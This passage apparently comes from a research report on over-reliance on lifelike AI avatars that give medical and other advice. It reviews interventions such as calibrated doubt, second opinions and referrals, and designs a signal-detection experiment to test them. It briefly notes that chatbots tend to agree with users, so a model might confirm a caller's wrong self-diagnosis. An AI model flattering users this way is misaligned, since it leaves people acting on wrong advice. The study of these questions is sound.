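Random doubt still lowered agreement with right answers, by 3 points in the first-person group, while lowering agreement with wrong answers by about 8. At those rates, it would reduce the total number of right decisions for any AI that was right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal version, the threshold is about 57%. Both figures are rough because the table covers only four questions of each kind, but a medical AI that is fit to use should be well above both.

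### Why doubt has to track error

Suppose an avatar gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, to callers who cannot check them. The callers follow 90% of the answers it gives confidently and 50% of those it hesitates over.

| Where the avatar hesitates | Right answers followed, out of 80 | Wrong answers followed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72 | 18 |
| On 20 answers at random | About 66 | About 16 |
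| On 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 70 | 12 |
| On 20 right answers | 64 | 18 |

If the avatar hesitates at random, these callers lose about six right answers and avoid about two wrong ones. If it hesitates mostly when it is wrong, they lose two right answers and avoid six wrong ones. The avatar's expression could be identical in both cases, but the second requires the company to have a good estimate of when its model is likely to be wrong.

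*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident in an AI and less likely to accept its answers, but no more accurate. It also describes a case in which the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because users struggled with the same cases that the AI was unsure about. Most patients are in that position. If the AI can't tell whether a caller's sore calf is a strain or a clot, neither can the caller. Hearing "I'm not sure" may only worry her, whereas "I can't rule out a clot, so someone needs to look at it tonight" gives her something to do.

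The exact wording of an answer also affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 84% of the time when it began "I am sure it's". The rates were 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's", though few speakers would intend any difference between those two. All the published percentages are multiples of four, so each may come from only about 25 judgements, and some of the gap between 52% and 80% could be chance.

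A number would be less ambiguous. Zukerman and Maruf, in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, compared statements such as "the AI is 90% confident" with a track record such as 180 correct predictions out of 200. Whether people accepted a prediction depended mainly on the model's confidence. The number therefore helps if it is accurate, but makes things worse if the avatar is 90% confident about the muscle strain.

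Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, cites Kim and colleagues' experiment in recommending that AI systems express uncertainty in the first person. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the system's intended users.

### Doubt in a voice and a face

An avatar on a video call can seem unsure without saying so. According to *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), doubtful speakers typically take longer to answer, pause more, speak more slowly and end on a rising note. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reports that listeners use much the same signs to judge a speaker's confidence, including in synthetic speech.

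People can also read doubt from an artificial face. For *Understanding RUTH*, researchers catalogued the signals people give when unsure and copied them onto an animated character called RUTH. Viewers could recognize different levels of uncertainty in the animation, as they could in real people. In *Expressing Uncertainty with a Talking Head in a Multimodal Question-Answering System*, Marsi and van Rooden argue that visual and audio signals convey doubt better than words, and cite unpublished work in which users preferred the visual signals.

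Newer projects automate the process. *Natural Expression of a Machine Learning Model’s Uncertainty* transferred people's doubtful words and gestures to videos of virtual agents, had online workers rate how unsure each agent seemed, and trained a model to generate such behaviour.

In *Towards Trust Calibration in Socially Interactive Agents*, Galland, Clavel and Ochs (2026) used GPT-5.4, a general language model, to write a virtual guide's lines and the instructions for its face, gestures and tone of voice. The guide helps someone out of a park full of traps. They told the model how capable the guide should seem, and viewers perceived the intended differences.

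That study tested what viewers noticed. People can notice that an adviser is unsure and still follow its advice, especially if they have no better idea themselves. Galland and colleagues also set one level of ability for a whole speech, but a caller needs to know which answer is doubtful.

They also found that when the prompt gave the guide a gender, GPT-5.4 tended to give men behaviour that people associate with ability and women behaviour that people associate with kindness. A male avatar might therefore look surer of an answer than a female avatar with the same medical knowledge, and callers might believe him more just because of that.

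Body language is also ambiguous. *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Virtual Agents* lists several reasons why people look away in conversation, including to show they are thinking, to manage turn-taking and to make the conversation less intimate. A caller who sees the avatar glance aside can't easily tell which purpose the glance is meant to serve.

Delays create a similar problem. If people take a slow answer as a sign of doubt, an avatar on a poor connection may seem unsure of everything. Cutting the delay, as Tavus did with Griffin, may make an avatar seem surer of its answers without improving them.

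The avatar may say "I'm not sure" with a firm nod unless designers pass an estimate of the likely error to the programs that produce its voice and face. Until someone tests whether a doubtful face changes what callers do, it seems safer to state the doubt plainly and make the face match.

### Asking callers to think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before they accept a recommendation. Ideally, they then follow wrong advice less often and right advice as often as before. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tried making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, making them wait for it, and letting them choose whether to see it.

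Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) report in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* that these measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, users gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most, so a company that judges its avatar by customer satisfaction would probably remove the measures.

Ashktorab and colleagues had less success when they adapted the idea to language models. They asked 34 people to write customer-support answers with an AI that sometimes made things up. In one version, people had to write their own answer first. The measures improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the AI's made-up information. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A patient could similarly agree both that she should see a doctor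 and that it is only a strain, and then wait until Monday.

Several experiments on advice used this safeguard, asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. People still gave way in more than half of the disagreements in Kopka and colleagues' symptom-checker trial and Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments, so answering first is clearly not enough to make people stick to their answer. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, though, so people might have given way even more often without it.

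In a spoken consultation, the avatar would have to ask for the woman's view early, before its questions and expressions revealed its own. It might say, "Before I tell you what I think, what would you do tonight if you couldn't reach me?" She might reply that it's probably a strain and she would wait.

That answer could make matters worse. Chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to, so a model that has heard her theory may be more likely to confirm it, and people grow more confident when an AI agrees with them. The software could withhold her opinion until the model has made its own assessment, but this is hard because people mix opinions with symptoms. For example, "I think I pulled it getting off the plane" includes her wrong theory that she pulled a muscle, along with the most important fact in the case, that she had been on a flight.

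It might work better for the avatar to ask, after giving its advice, "What would make you go to hospital before Monday?" If she has no answer, the avatar can list the danger signs of a clot, such as swelling or shortness of breath, and she may realise that her calf is already swollen. The avatar would also have to wait through an awkward silence while she thought. Nobody seems to have tested this, and requiring more effort from people does not always help. In the experiment with the cartoon watchdog, warnings that people had to answer in writing did no better than warnings they could dismiss.

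### Explanations and sources

An explanation can make people accept more of an AI's advice, both right and wrong, when it should help them spot faulty reasoning so that they follow the right advice and reject the wrong. Degachi and colleagues cite several studies in which just adding an explanation increased over-reliance. In one, by Si and others, people found ChatGPT's explanations convincing even when they were incorrect, and trusted ChatGPT by default because they did not know the topic.

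A spoken explanation may be even harder to judge. If the man in the white coat described how sitting still for hours stiffens a muscle, the woman would have another reason to believe him but nothing to check his explanation against.

Sources are different because they can lead the user away from the avatar. Degachi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which people who clicked on the links in an AI's answers were more accurate and better at deciding when to rely on it. But people who click may just be more careful, and most people don't click. In Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment on doubt, people clicked a link for only about a third of the answers, but for about two-thirds of the answers they said they had based their decision on their own reading of the linked sources. One participant assumed that the AI was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

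A link can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they offered weak support.

Their own study covers real conversations with chatbots, including 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 31.9% of them, the chatbot's answer invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The true gap may be smaller, because saved conversations sometimes lose their links and the search for appeals to authority was broad. On a video call, an avatar makes these appeals aloud, with a phrase such as "according to the national guidelines", and the user has no link to click.

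Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those exchanges. Asking "Are you sure?" is easy on a call too, but the system that made the mistake also gives the reply.

The avatar's manner may affect whether people look beyond its answers. Degachi and colleagues gave 57 people a health search agent with one of two personalities, which differed in warmth and formality, and found signs that the personality influenced how often people used the source pages.

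Showing the relevant passage on the screen might work better for an avatar than offering a link. If the avatar stopped talking while the woman read that pain in one calf after a long flight needs attention the same day, she would see the contradiction without searching for it. This depends on the software choosing the right passage. If it searched for "muscle strain" because that was the model's initial diagnosis, the text would support the mistake.

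### A second opinion from another system

A second AI could check the avatar's advice. If it catches a mistake before the avatar speaks, the caller never hears the wrong answer. When the company can't tell which system is right, it could show the caller the disagreement.

Experiments without lifelike faces suggest that disagreement between AIs strongly affects whether people follow their advice. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people were much less likely to give up a right answer when one of the three AIs disagreed with the other two, which were wrong. A mistaken dissenter would presumably also make people less likely to follow right advice, so a second system, like expressed doubt, should disagree mostly when the first system is wrong.

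Agreement between AIs is the greater danger. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams abandoned right answers far more often when two AIs supported the same wrong one. Two systems built on the same language model are likely to share many of their mistakes, so a caller who hears that "a second system has confirmed this" learns almost nothing. The second opinion is more useful if it comes from a different model that is given the woman's symptoms but not the first model's diagnosis.

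The experiment closest to testing a visible correction used a human adviser. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their university courses in a simulated advice session. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Then either an AI caught the error, automatically or at the adviser's request, or the adviser fixed it without help.

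Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but those who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use it again. The AI that caught the mistake did not gain any trust. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues could not measure over-reliance, because the final advice was always right. If callers react to avatars in the same way, a visible correction would make them more cautious about the avatar, which would give a company a commercial reason to hide the correction. Whether that caution is deserved depends on how many errors the second system misses.

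### Referrals, summaries and pauses

A licensed doctor or nurse can examine the leg, which no software on a video call can do. If the avatar refers callers to one, fewer should act on wrong advice, as long as the appointment comes soon enough. Callers who received correct advice lose some time and perhaps a fee.

Referring every caller to a doctor would be little better than a standard disclaimer, because callers would soon ignore the advice and those who followed it would fill clinics with minor complaints. Referring only the doubtful cases leaves the decision to the system whose judgement is in question. The avatar that diagnosed a strain, for example, did not treat the case as needing a doctor. Doctors could avoid this by writing a fixed rule, which the language model cannot override, that sends any caller with one-sided calf pain after a long journey to a human. On a Friday evening, that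 human would have to be a nurse who could join the call.

Companies may also dislike referrals because they can make an agent seem less competent. Degachi and colleagues cite a study by Lupetti and others in which people were less likely to call an agent competent if it made referrals to professionals at a local hospital. This effect would be an improvement for an avatar that seems more competent than it is.

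A written summary would restore some of the advantages of text, since the caller could reread it or show it to someone else. It might help people follow correct advice, because participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial often left out correct suggestions that the AI had made. But it would also preserve wrong advice. The summary would be most useful if it listed the facts the advice was based on. If the woman's summary left out her flight, she could see that the avatar had missed it.

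A pause before acting suits decisions that people might regret, such as moving a pension or signing a contract. It gives them time to ask someone else and to get away from a persuasive face. It would not have helped with the calf, because the wrong advice was to wait. A compulsory pause could be dangerous for a patient whose avatar had rightly told her to go to hospital.

The ranking below starts with the measure that has the best evidence for reducing over-reliance on a face, though even that evidence comes mostly from studies that used text.

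| Measure | Following of right advice | Following of wrong advice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doubt that tracks error | Slightly down | Down | Text experiment with right and wrong answers, though the doubt was random; viewers can read doubt from animated faces |
| 2. Second opinion from a different system | Down when the second system is wrong | Down if the systems disagree, up if they share the mistake | Experiments with panels of text AIs |
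| 3. Asking for the caller's view first | Little change | Down if the caller can judge the advice | On-screen decision tools, with weaker results for language models |
| 4. Sources on screen | Little change | Down for callers who read them, perhaps up for those who don't | Text, mostly comparing people who chose to click with people who didn't |
| 5. Referral to a licensed human | Delayed by a visit | Down if the visit comes in time | No test of reliance |
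| 6. Written summary | Up | Down only if it exposes the error | No test |
| 7. Pause before acting | Delayed | Down for hasty decisions, no change if the advice is to wait | No test with a face |
| 8. Non-human appearance | Perhaps down | Perhaps down | Animal characters with faces, which were no less influential or well rated than human ones |
| 9. Spoken explanations | Up | Up | Text experiments, which suggest that explanations can increase over-reliance |

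## How to test whether a face causes over-reliance

One experiment could measure how much over-reliance a lifelike face causes and test what reduces it. It would have to distinguish a greater readiness to follow advice from a weaker ability to spot bad advice, because researchers can't tell them apart just by counting how often people follow advice.

### Two rates and two scores

H is the share of right advice that people follow, and F is the share of wrong advice that they follow. F is therefore the rate of over-reliance, and 1 − H is the rate of under-reliance. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, turns these rates into two scores:

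d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose a client finds some advice more plausible than other advice, and follows any that is above a certain cut-off. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but some wrong advice sounds better than some right advice. The score d′ measures discrimination, or how well she tells right advice from wrong. It is the distance between the average plausibility of the two. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) notes that a d′ of zero means no ability to tell them apart. The score c measures where she sets the cut-off, and is negative if she follows advice readily and positive if she tends to reject it.

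The model assumes that right and wrong advice vary in plausibility by the same amount. Researchers can't confirm this from a single pair of rates, so they should always report H and F alongside the scores.

### When following more advice helps

In this invented example, a face makes people follow more of both kinds of advice:

| | Without a face | With a face |
|---|---|---|
| H, right advice followed | 80% | 88% |
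| F, wrong advice followed | 50% | 62% |
| d′, discrimination | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| c, readiness to follow | −0.42 | −0.74 |

The face has made people more willing to follow the AI's advice but has barely changed how well they tell good advice from bad. Whether that extra willingness helps them depends on how often the AI is right.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right answer. If the AI is right on 75 questions out of 100, the face adds 6 right decisions (8% of 75) and 3 wrong ones (12% of 25). If the AI is right on only 50, the face adds 4 right decisions and 6 wrong ones. In general, where p is the AI's accuracy, the face improves decisions if

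0.08 × p > 0.12 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 60%.

That treats the two errors as equally bad. If following wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the right-hand side becomes 1.2 × (1 − p), and the threshold rises to about 94%. An AI that is right 90% of the time would then do more harm with this face than without it.

Costs also determine how readily a person should follow advice. If R is the cost of following wrong advice divided by the cost of rejecting right advice, the best cut-off is

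c = ln[R × (1 − p) / p] / d′

For someone with a d′ of 0.84 and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the best cut-off, c, is about −2.6 if following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful. This means following almost everything. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm, the best cut-off is about +0.1, which means rejecting advice slightly more readily than following it. The face in the example lowers c, so it moves people towards the best cut-off in the first case and away from it in the second.

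The thresholds are based on the assumption that H and F stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy. That is reasonable for new clients who never learn whether the advice was right, but less reasonable for regular users who find out. With more than two options, someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer, so the face would do less harm and the threshold would be lower.

### Real experiments with a similar pattern

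In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed more advice without getting better at judging it. The 240 participants, who lived in Germany or Austria, each decided whether 16 cars were overpriced. The simplest interface showed only the AI's verdict, while the most detailed one also showed separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications, with an explanation of each.

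From the published rates, d′ works out to 0.31 with the plainest interface and 0.38 with the richest, while c falls from −0.31 to −0.56. By a rough calculation, the true change in d′ could be anywhere from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.3, so the study can't rule out a modest effect on discrimination. The shift in c, toward greater readiness to follow the advice, is clearer.

Most of that shift came from cars on which the photo and specification verdicts agreed. When participants could see the agreement, they followed 80% of right advice instead of 71%, and 75% of wrong advice instead of 62.5%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. A face could have a similar effect, since it is also reassuring but unrelated to accuracy.

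The rates in the invented example are also realistic. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India followed 84.7% of a chatbot's right advice and 58.7% of its wrong advice in clear-cut cases, which gives a d′ of 0.80. When the chatbot presented itself as a friend, they followed 90% of its wrong advice, significantly more than with a neutral chatbot. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that F can rise a lot without a face.

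### What people would have answered alone

F includes people who would have chosen the wrong answer without any advice. To find out which people the AI misled, researchers have to ask for each person's answer before the AI gives its own.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two ratios based on this idea. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both.

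To apply them to the invented example, suppose that 60 people in 100 would choose correctly alone, and that nobody abandons an answer the AI confirms. Of 100 people who receive wrong advice, 40 had already chosen the same wrong answer. Without a face, F is 50%, so the advice misled another 10 people out of the 60 who had been right. With a face, F is 62%, so it misled 22 of them. The same reasoning for right advice gives these ratios:

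| | Without a face | With a face |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (relative AI reliance) | 50% | 70% |
| Kept their own right answer (relative self-reliance) | 83% | 63% |

The share of people misled by wrong advice more than doubled, from 17% to 37%, while F rose by only 12 points. When d′ is calculated from the disagreements alone, it falls slightly, from 0.97 without a face to 0.86 with one, whereas it rose slightly when calculated from the overall rates. Both calculations are legitimate, so researchers should commit to one before they see the results. The overall rates are more useful to a company that wants to know how many clients will act on bad advice, while the ratios are better for finding out what the advice changed.

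The ratios can also mislead when read separately. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was wrong on half of them. Participants who received no explanations kept their own right answer 72% of the time, and the researchers took this as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But those participants switched in 30% of cases when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong (a d′ of only 0.04), so they were ignoring most of the advice regardless of whether it was correct.

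People sometimes trust an AI too little to begin with. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory to analyse ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The AIs were right in 77% of cases, so people would usually have gained by following more advice. Some participants were specialists, who may be more attached to their own judgement than a patient would be. If clients were equally reluctant, a face that made them more willing to follow advice could well help.

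Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Twenty of them asked people for their own answer first, at least some of the time. Ten of the 22 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, ten compared only the advice with the final decision, and two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that also counts cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

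The woman with the sore calf is one of those cases if she already suspected a strained muscle. Neither of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would include her, and F would not show whether the avatar had made her more confident in her wrong guess, so researchers would also need to measure her confidence before and after the advice.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

Trust ratings are easier to collect than decisions, but two advisers can get very different ratings even when they have the same effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a text chat with GPT-5.5 or another participant, and others decided without advice.

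People rated the AI much more trustworthy than the human, by 0.92 standard deviations. But average donations did not differ significantly between AI advice (£25.80), human advice (£28.30) and no advice (£30.40). One likely reason is that the AI and the human advisers recommended almost the same amounts. There is no right amount to give to charity, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was excessive.

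A better way to measure expectations is to ask people to pay for the AI's help. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw an AI fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams. They could then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who bids 27 cents for a 50-cent reward is acting as if the chance of success is about 54%, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The AI's success rate had fallen from 90% to 50%, so people lowered their expectations much less than its performance warranted. However, they had to write the instructions for the new diagram themselves, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. If people bid more for the same advice from an avatar than from a voice, the face has raised their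 expectations.

### Four versions of the same adviser

The experiment would compare four versions of an AI adviser: text, voice alone, a stylised avatar and a photorealistic avatar. Every version would use identical words, and the three that speak would use the same recordings. The most important comparison is between the photorealistic avatar and voice alone, because only the picture differs. Comparing voice alone with text would show how much speech alone matters.

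A transcript of each spoken answer should stay on the screen. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compared an avatar with text in virtual reality. Some users disliked having to wait for the avatar to finish speaking and not being able to read its answer, while others found listening easier. Without a transcript, people might follow more of the avatar's wrong advice simply because they could not reread it.

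The researchers would need several faces, because people may respond to the particular face if each version has only one. They could use a dozen, varied in age, sex and ethnicity, and make each one in photorealistic and stylised forms. The advisers would all wear ordinary clothes, because a white coat would add a sign of expertise that the voice lacks. Everyone would be told that the adviser was an AI. The researchers should still ask at the end what people believed, because in Maier and colleagues' experiment, only 64% of those who chatted with a human thought they had.

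Recorded answers keep the words identical but leave out the conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that conversations with an AI were substantially more persuasive than a fixed message stating its answer. A second stage should therefore use live versions of the AI built on the same language model, even though their words would differ.

### Cases with right and wrong advice

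Each participant would decide what to do in 27 short cases, nine each from medicine, law and finance. In one, a tenant has to decide whether to leave by the date on an eviction notice. The AI's advice would be wrong in three cases from each field. The wrong advice should repeat mistakes that real models have made, because invented errors may be too easy to spot.

Every case would need both a right and a wrong piece of advice, and the software would randomly choose which one each participant received. Otherwise, the wrong advice might fall on the hardest cases, and F would reflect the difficulty of those cases as well as people's judgement. A panel of professionals would agree on the right answers beforehand.

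The researchers should also test the cases on people who receive no advice and keep the cases that about 60% of them get right, so that advice can either raise or lower accuracy. Most reliance studies use members of the public, which Raees and Papangelis consider a weakness when the task is one that specialists normally do. In this study, using the public is an advantage because they are the clients of an AI doctor or lawyer.

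Most participants would give their own answer before hearing the advice, with "I have no idea" as an option. But committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to change it, and many real clients never do this before getting advice. A randomly chosen quarter of participants should therefore skip this step. Comparing them with the others would also show whether answering first reduces over-reliance. Results from this quarter would count towards H and F but not towards the two ratios.

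### Payment and checking

Participants should have something to lose by being wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and offered them AI advice that was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

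The payments made people more careful. When participants were reminded of the stakes before every question, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share they answered correctly rose from 11% to 16%. People with access to the AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. An experiment with no payments might therefore exaggerate over-reliance, but small payments seem unlikely to remove it.

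For professional advice, the option to decline to answer could be replaced with an option to ask a human professional. Suppose participants earn 50p for a right decision, lose 50p from a starting sum for a wrong one, and earn a guaranteed 20p for asking, as though they had paid the professional 30p for the correct answer. Participants who want to maximise their earnings should then ask unless they are at least 70% sure. In cases where a mistake could kill, the penalty for following wrong advice should be larger, so participants would need to be more confident before deciding not to ask.

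Participants could also search the web inside the experiment, replay the advice or open its source. The software would record these actions, so researchers could see whether people check less when a face gives the advice and whether they check more when the advice is wrong. Researchers should compare everyone assigned to each version, because people who choose to check may be more careful to begin with.

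Confidence ratings would show whether the adviser made people more confident in their wrong answers, but asking for them may change behaviour. In the unpaid versions of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 17% of questions in the one experiment that asked for confidence and at least 32% in the others. The researchers suspected that rating their confidence had encouraged people to guess. It would be safer to ask only half the participants for ratings.

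### Adding interventions and repeated sessions

The experiment would test each version of the adviser under three conditions: no intervention, spoken doubt when the AI is likely to be wrong, and a second opinion from a different model. That makes 12 groups. Each version needs all three conditions because an intervention that works in text may fail with a face, for instance if the avatar says it is unsure but looks certain.

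The AI's doubt has to be as imperfect as it would be in a real product. The AI might show doubt on six of its nine wrong answers and three of its 18 right ones, depending on how well the model's confidence predicts its errors. The second opinion should also sometimes support a wrong answer. If either were perfect, the researchers would learn only how people respond to a system that nobody can build.

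Participants would complete three sessions of nine cases each, a week apart, and half the participants would learn the right answers after each session. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that this feedback will matter. In that study, people who learned the right answers ended up trusting an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. If a face makes people slower to learn from feedback, a single session could miss the harm.

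### Debriefing

Participants would hear false medical, legal and financial advice, and some might remember the advice but forget that it was false. At the end, they should see the correct answer to each of their cases and the reason for it. If they learned only that some of the advice was wrong, they wouldn't know which parts to disregard.

Because the sessions are spread over three weeks, participants could act on a wrong answer before the last debriefing. Cases with dangerous advice, such as advice to ignore the signs of a blood clot, should therefore appear only in the final session and be corrected immediately afterwards. The researchers should also exclude people who are facing a problem like one in the cases.

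The consent form should say that some advice may be wrong. This could make everyone a little warier and so lower both H and F, but the comparison between groups would remain fair because they would all read the same form.

### How many people it would take

The number of people depends on what the experiment has to detect. Suppose each person sees one case with wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in F from 50% to 62%, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs

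n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.12²

which is about 265 people.

It is much harder to show that F rises by more than H. In the invented example, F rises by 12 points and H by 8, so the experiment has to detect a difference of 4 points while four rates all vary by chance. With one right and one wrong case per person, treated as independent, the calculation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.04²

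or about 3,700 people for each version. The average study that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 people in total.

A real loss of discrimination would be easier to find. If d′ fell from 0.84 to 0.54 while c stayed the same, H would fall from 80% to about 75% and F would rise from 50% to about 56%. Detecting that would take roughly 620 people per version.

Giving each person more cases reduces all these numbers, but with diminishing returns, because someone who followed one wrong answer is more likely than average to follow the next. The table shows how many people each version needs, with equal numbers of right and wrong cases. The third column assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions on different wrong cases.

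| Cases of each kind per person | F rises from 50% to 62%, decisions independent | F rises from 50% to 62%, decisions correlated | F rises 4 points more than H, decisions independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 265 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 66 | 106 | 920 |
| 8 | 33 | 80 | 460 |
| 16 | 17 | 66 | 230 |

Some of the similarity between a person's decisions does no harm when comparing F with H. Someone who follows all the advice raises both rates, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect. Differences in how well people judge advice do not cancel this way, and they would raise the numbers in the last column.

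The cases need to be varied as well as numerous. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, how often people decided correctly varied greatly between cars but hardly at all between people, partly because the AI was wrong about some of the cars. If an experiment used only two or three wrong answers, its result could depend on how convincing those answers were. Each participant's 27 cases should therefore be drawn from a larger pool, and the analysis should allow for differences between cases as well as between people. This analysis also avoids a problem with d′, which can't be calculated for an individual who follows every piece of wrong advice, because z(100%) is infinite.

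With 18 right and nine wrong cases per person, about 340 people per group could show that F rises 4 points more than H, if their decisions were independent. Recruiting 400 for each of the 12 groups, or 4,800 in total, would allow for some dropouts. Paying each person £9 an hour for three half-hour sessions would cost about £65,000 before bonuses. That is expensive for a psychology experiment, but a company about to offer an avatar to millions of patients could easily afford it.

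Adjusting for people's first answers may make the experiment more sensitive. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, the amount people first intended to give accounted for about 69% of the variation in what they finally gave, so adjusting for it removes much of the noise in a comparison between advisers. The gain would probably be smaller here, because people choose between two options instead of naming an amount.

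These cases are all imaginary, and no participant would actually have a sore leg. Giving real patients wrong advice on purpose would be unethical, but researchers could study the mistakes that a working service already makes. A service that answers callers by voice could show a randomly chosen half of them a face. Doctors who did not know which callers had seen the face would review every call within minutes and ring back anyone who had received dangerous advice.

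If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, each version would need about 5,300 callers to include 265 who received wrong advice. That is feasible, since the trial of symptom checkers in the Fitbit app had almost 14,000 participants. The quick callbacks would limit what researchers could observe, so immediately after each call they would have to ask the caller what he or she planned to do.

### What would count as success

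An intervention succeeds if F falls and H holds. Suppose that people follow 88% of right advice and 62% of wrong advice from the photorealistic avatar, as in the invented example. Three interventions might then have these results:

| | H | F | d′ | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 88% | 62% | 0.87 | |
| A | 87% | 45% | 1.25 | Over-reliance fell and H almost held |
| B | 78% | 50% | 0.77 | People became warier of all advice |
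| C | 94% | 62% | 1.25 | Under-reliance fell, but over-reliance did not |

Intervention B would look like a success in an experiment that used only wrong advice. Interventions A and C equally improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′), but only A protects them from the avatar's mistakes, so d′ can't be the only test.

No experiment can prove that H has not fallen at all, so the researchers have to decide in advance how large a fall they would accept. With 400 people per group and the same correlation of 0.2, they could expect to rule out a fall of more than about 3 points.

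How large a fall in H is acceptable depends on how accurate the AI is and how much harm each kind of error does. If the AI is right 90% of the time and both errors are equally harmful, F has to fall by 9 points to make up for each point lost from H. If following wrong advice is ten times as harmful as the other error, F has to fall by only 0.9. By that standard, intervention B would be worth having in an emergency service but would do harm in an app that helps people choose a savings account.

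Researchers should report referrals separately, counting how often people asked for a human professional after right advice and after wrong advice. An intervention could bring F close to zero by persuading everyone to ask a professional, but H would also collapse, and clients would hardly need the avatar. An intervention that raises referrals much more after wrong advice than after right advice is referring the people who most need a professional.

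The results should also show whether the intervention works as well with a face as without one. With 400 people per group, the experiment could detect a difference of about 8 points between how much F falls with the photorealistic avatar and how much it falls with the voice alone. If expressing doubt lowered F by 15 points with the voice alone but only 5 with the avatar, the company would have good reason to leave out the face or find a better way for it to show doubt.
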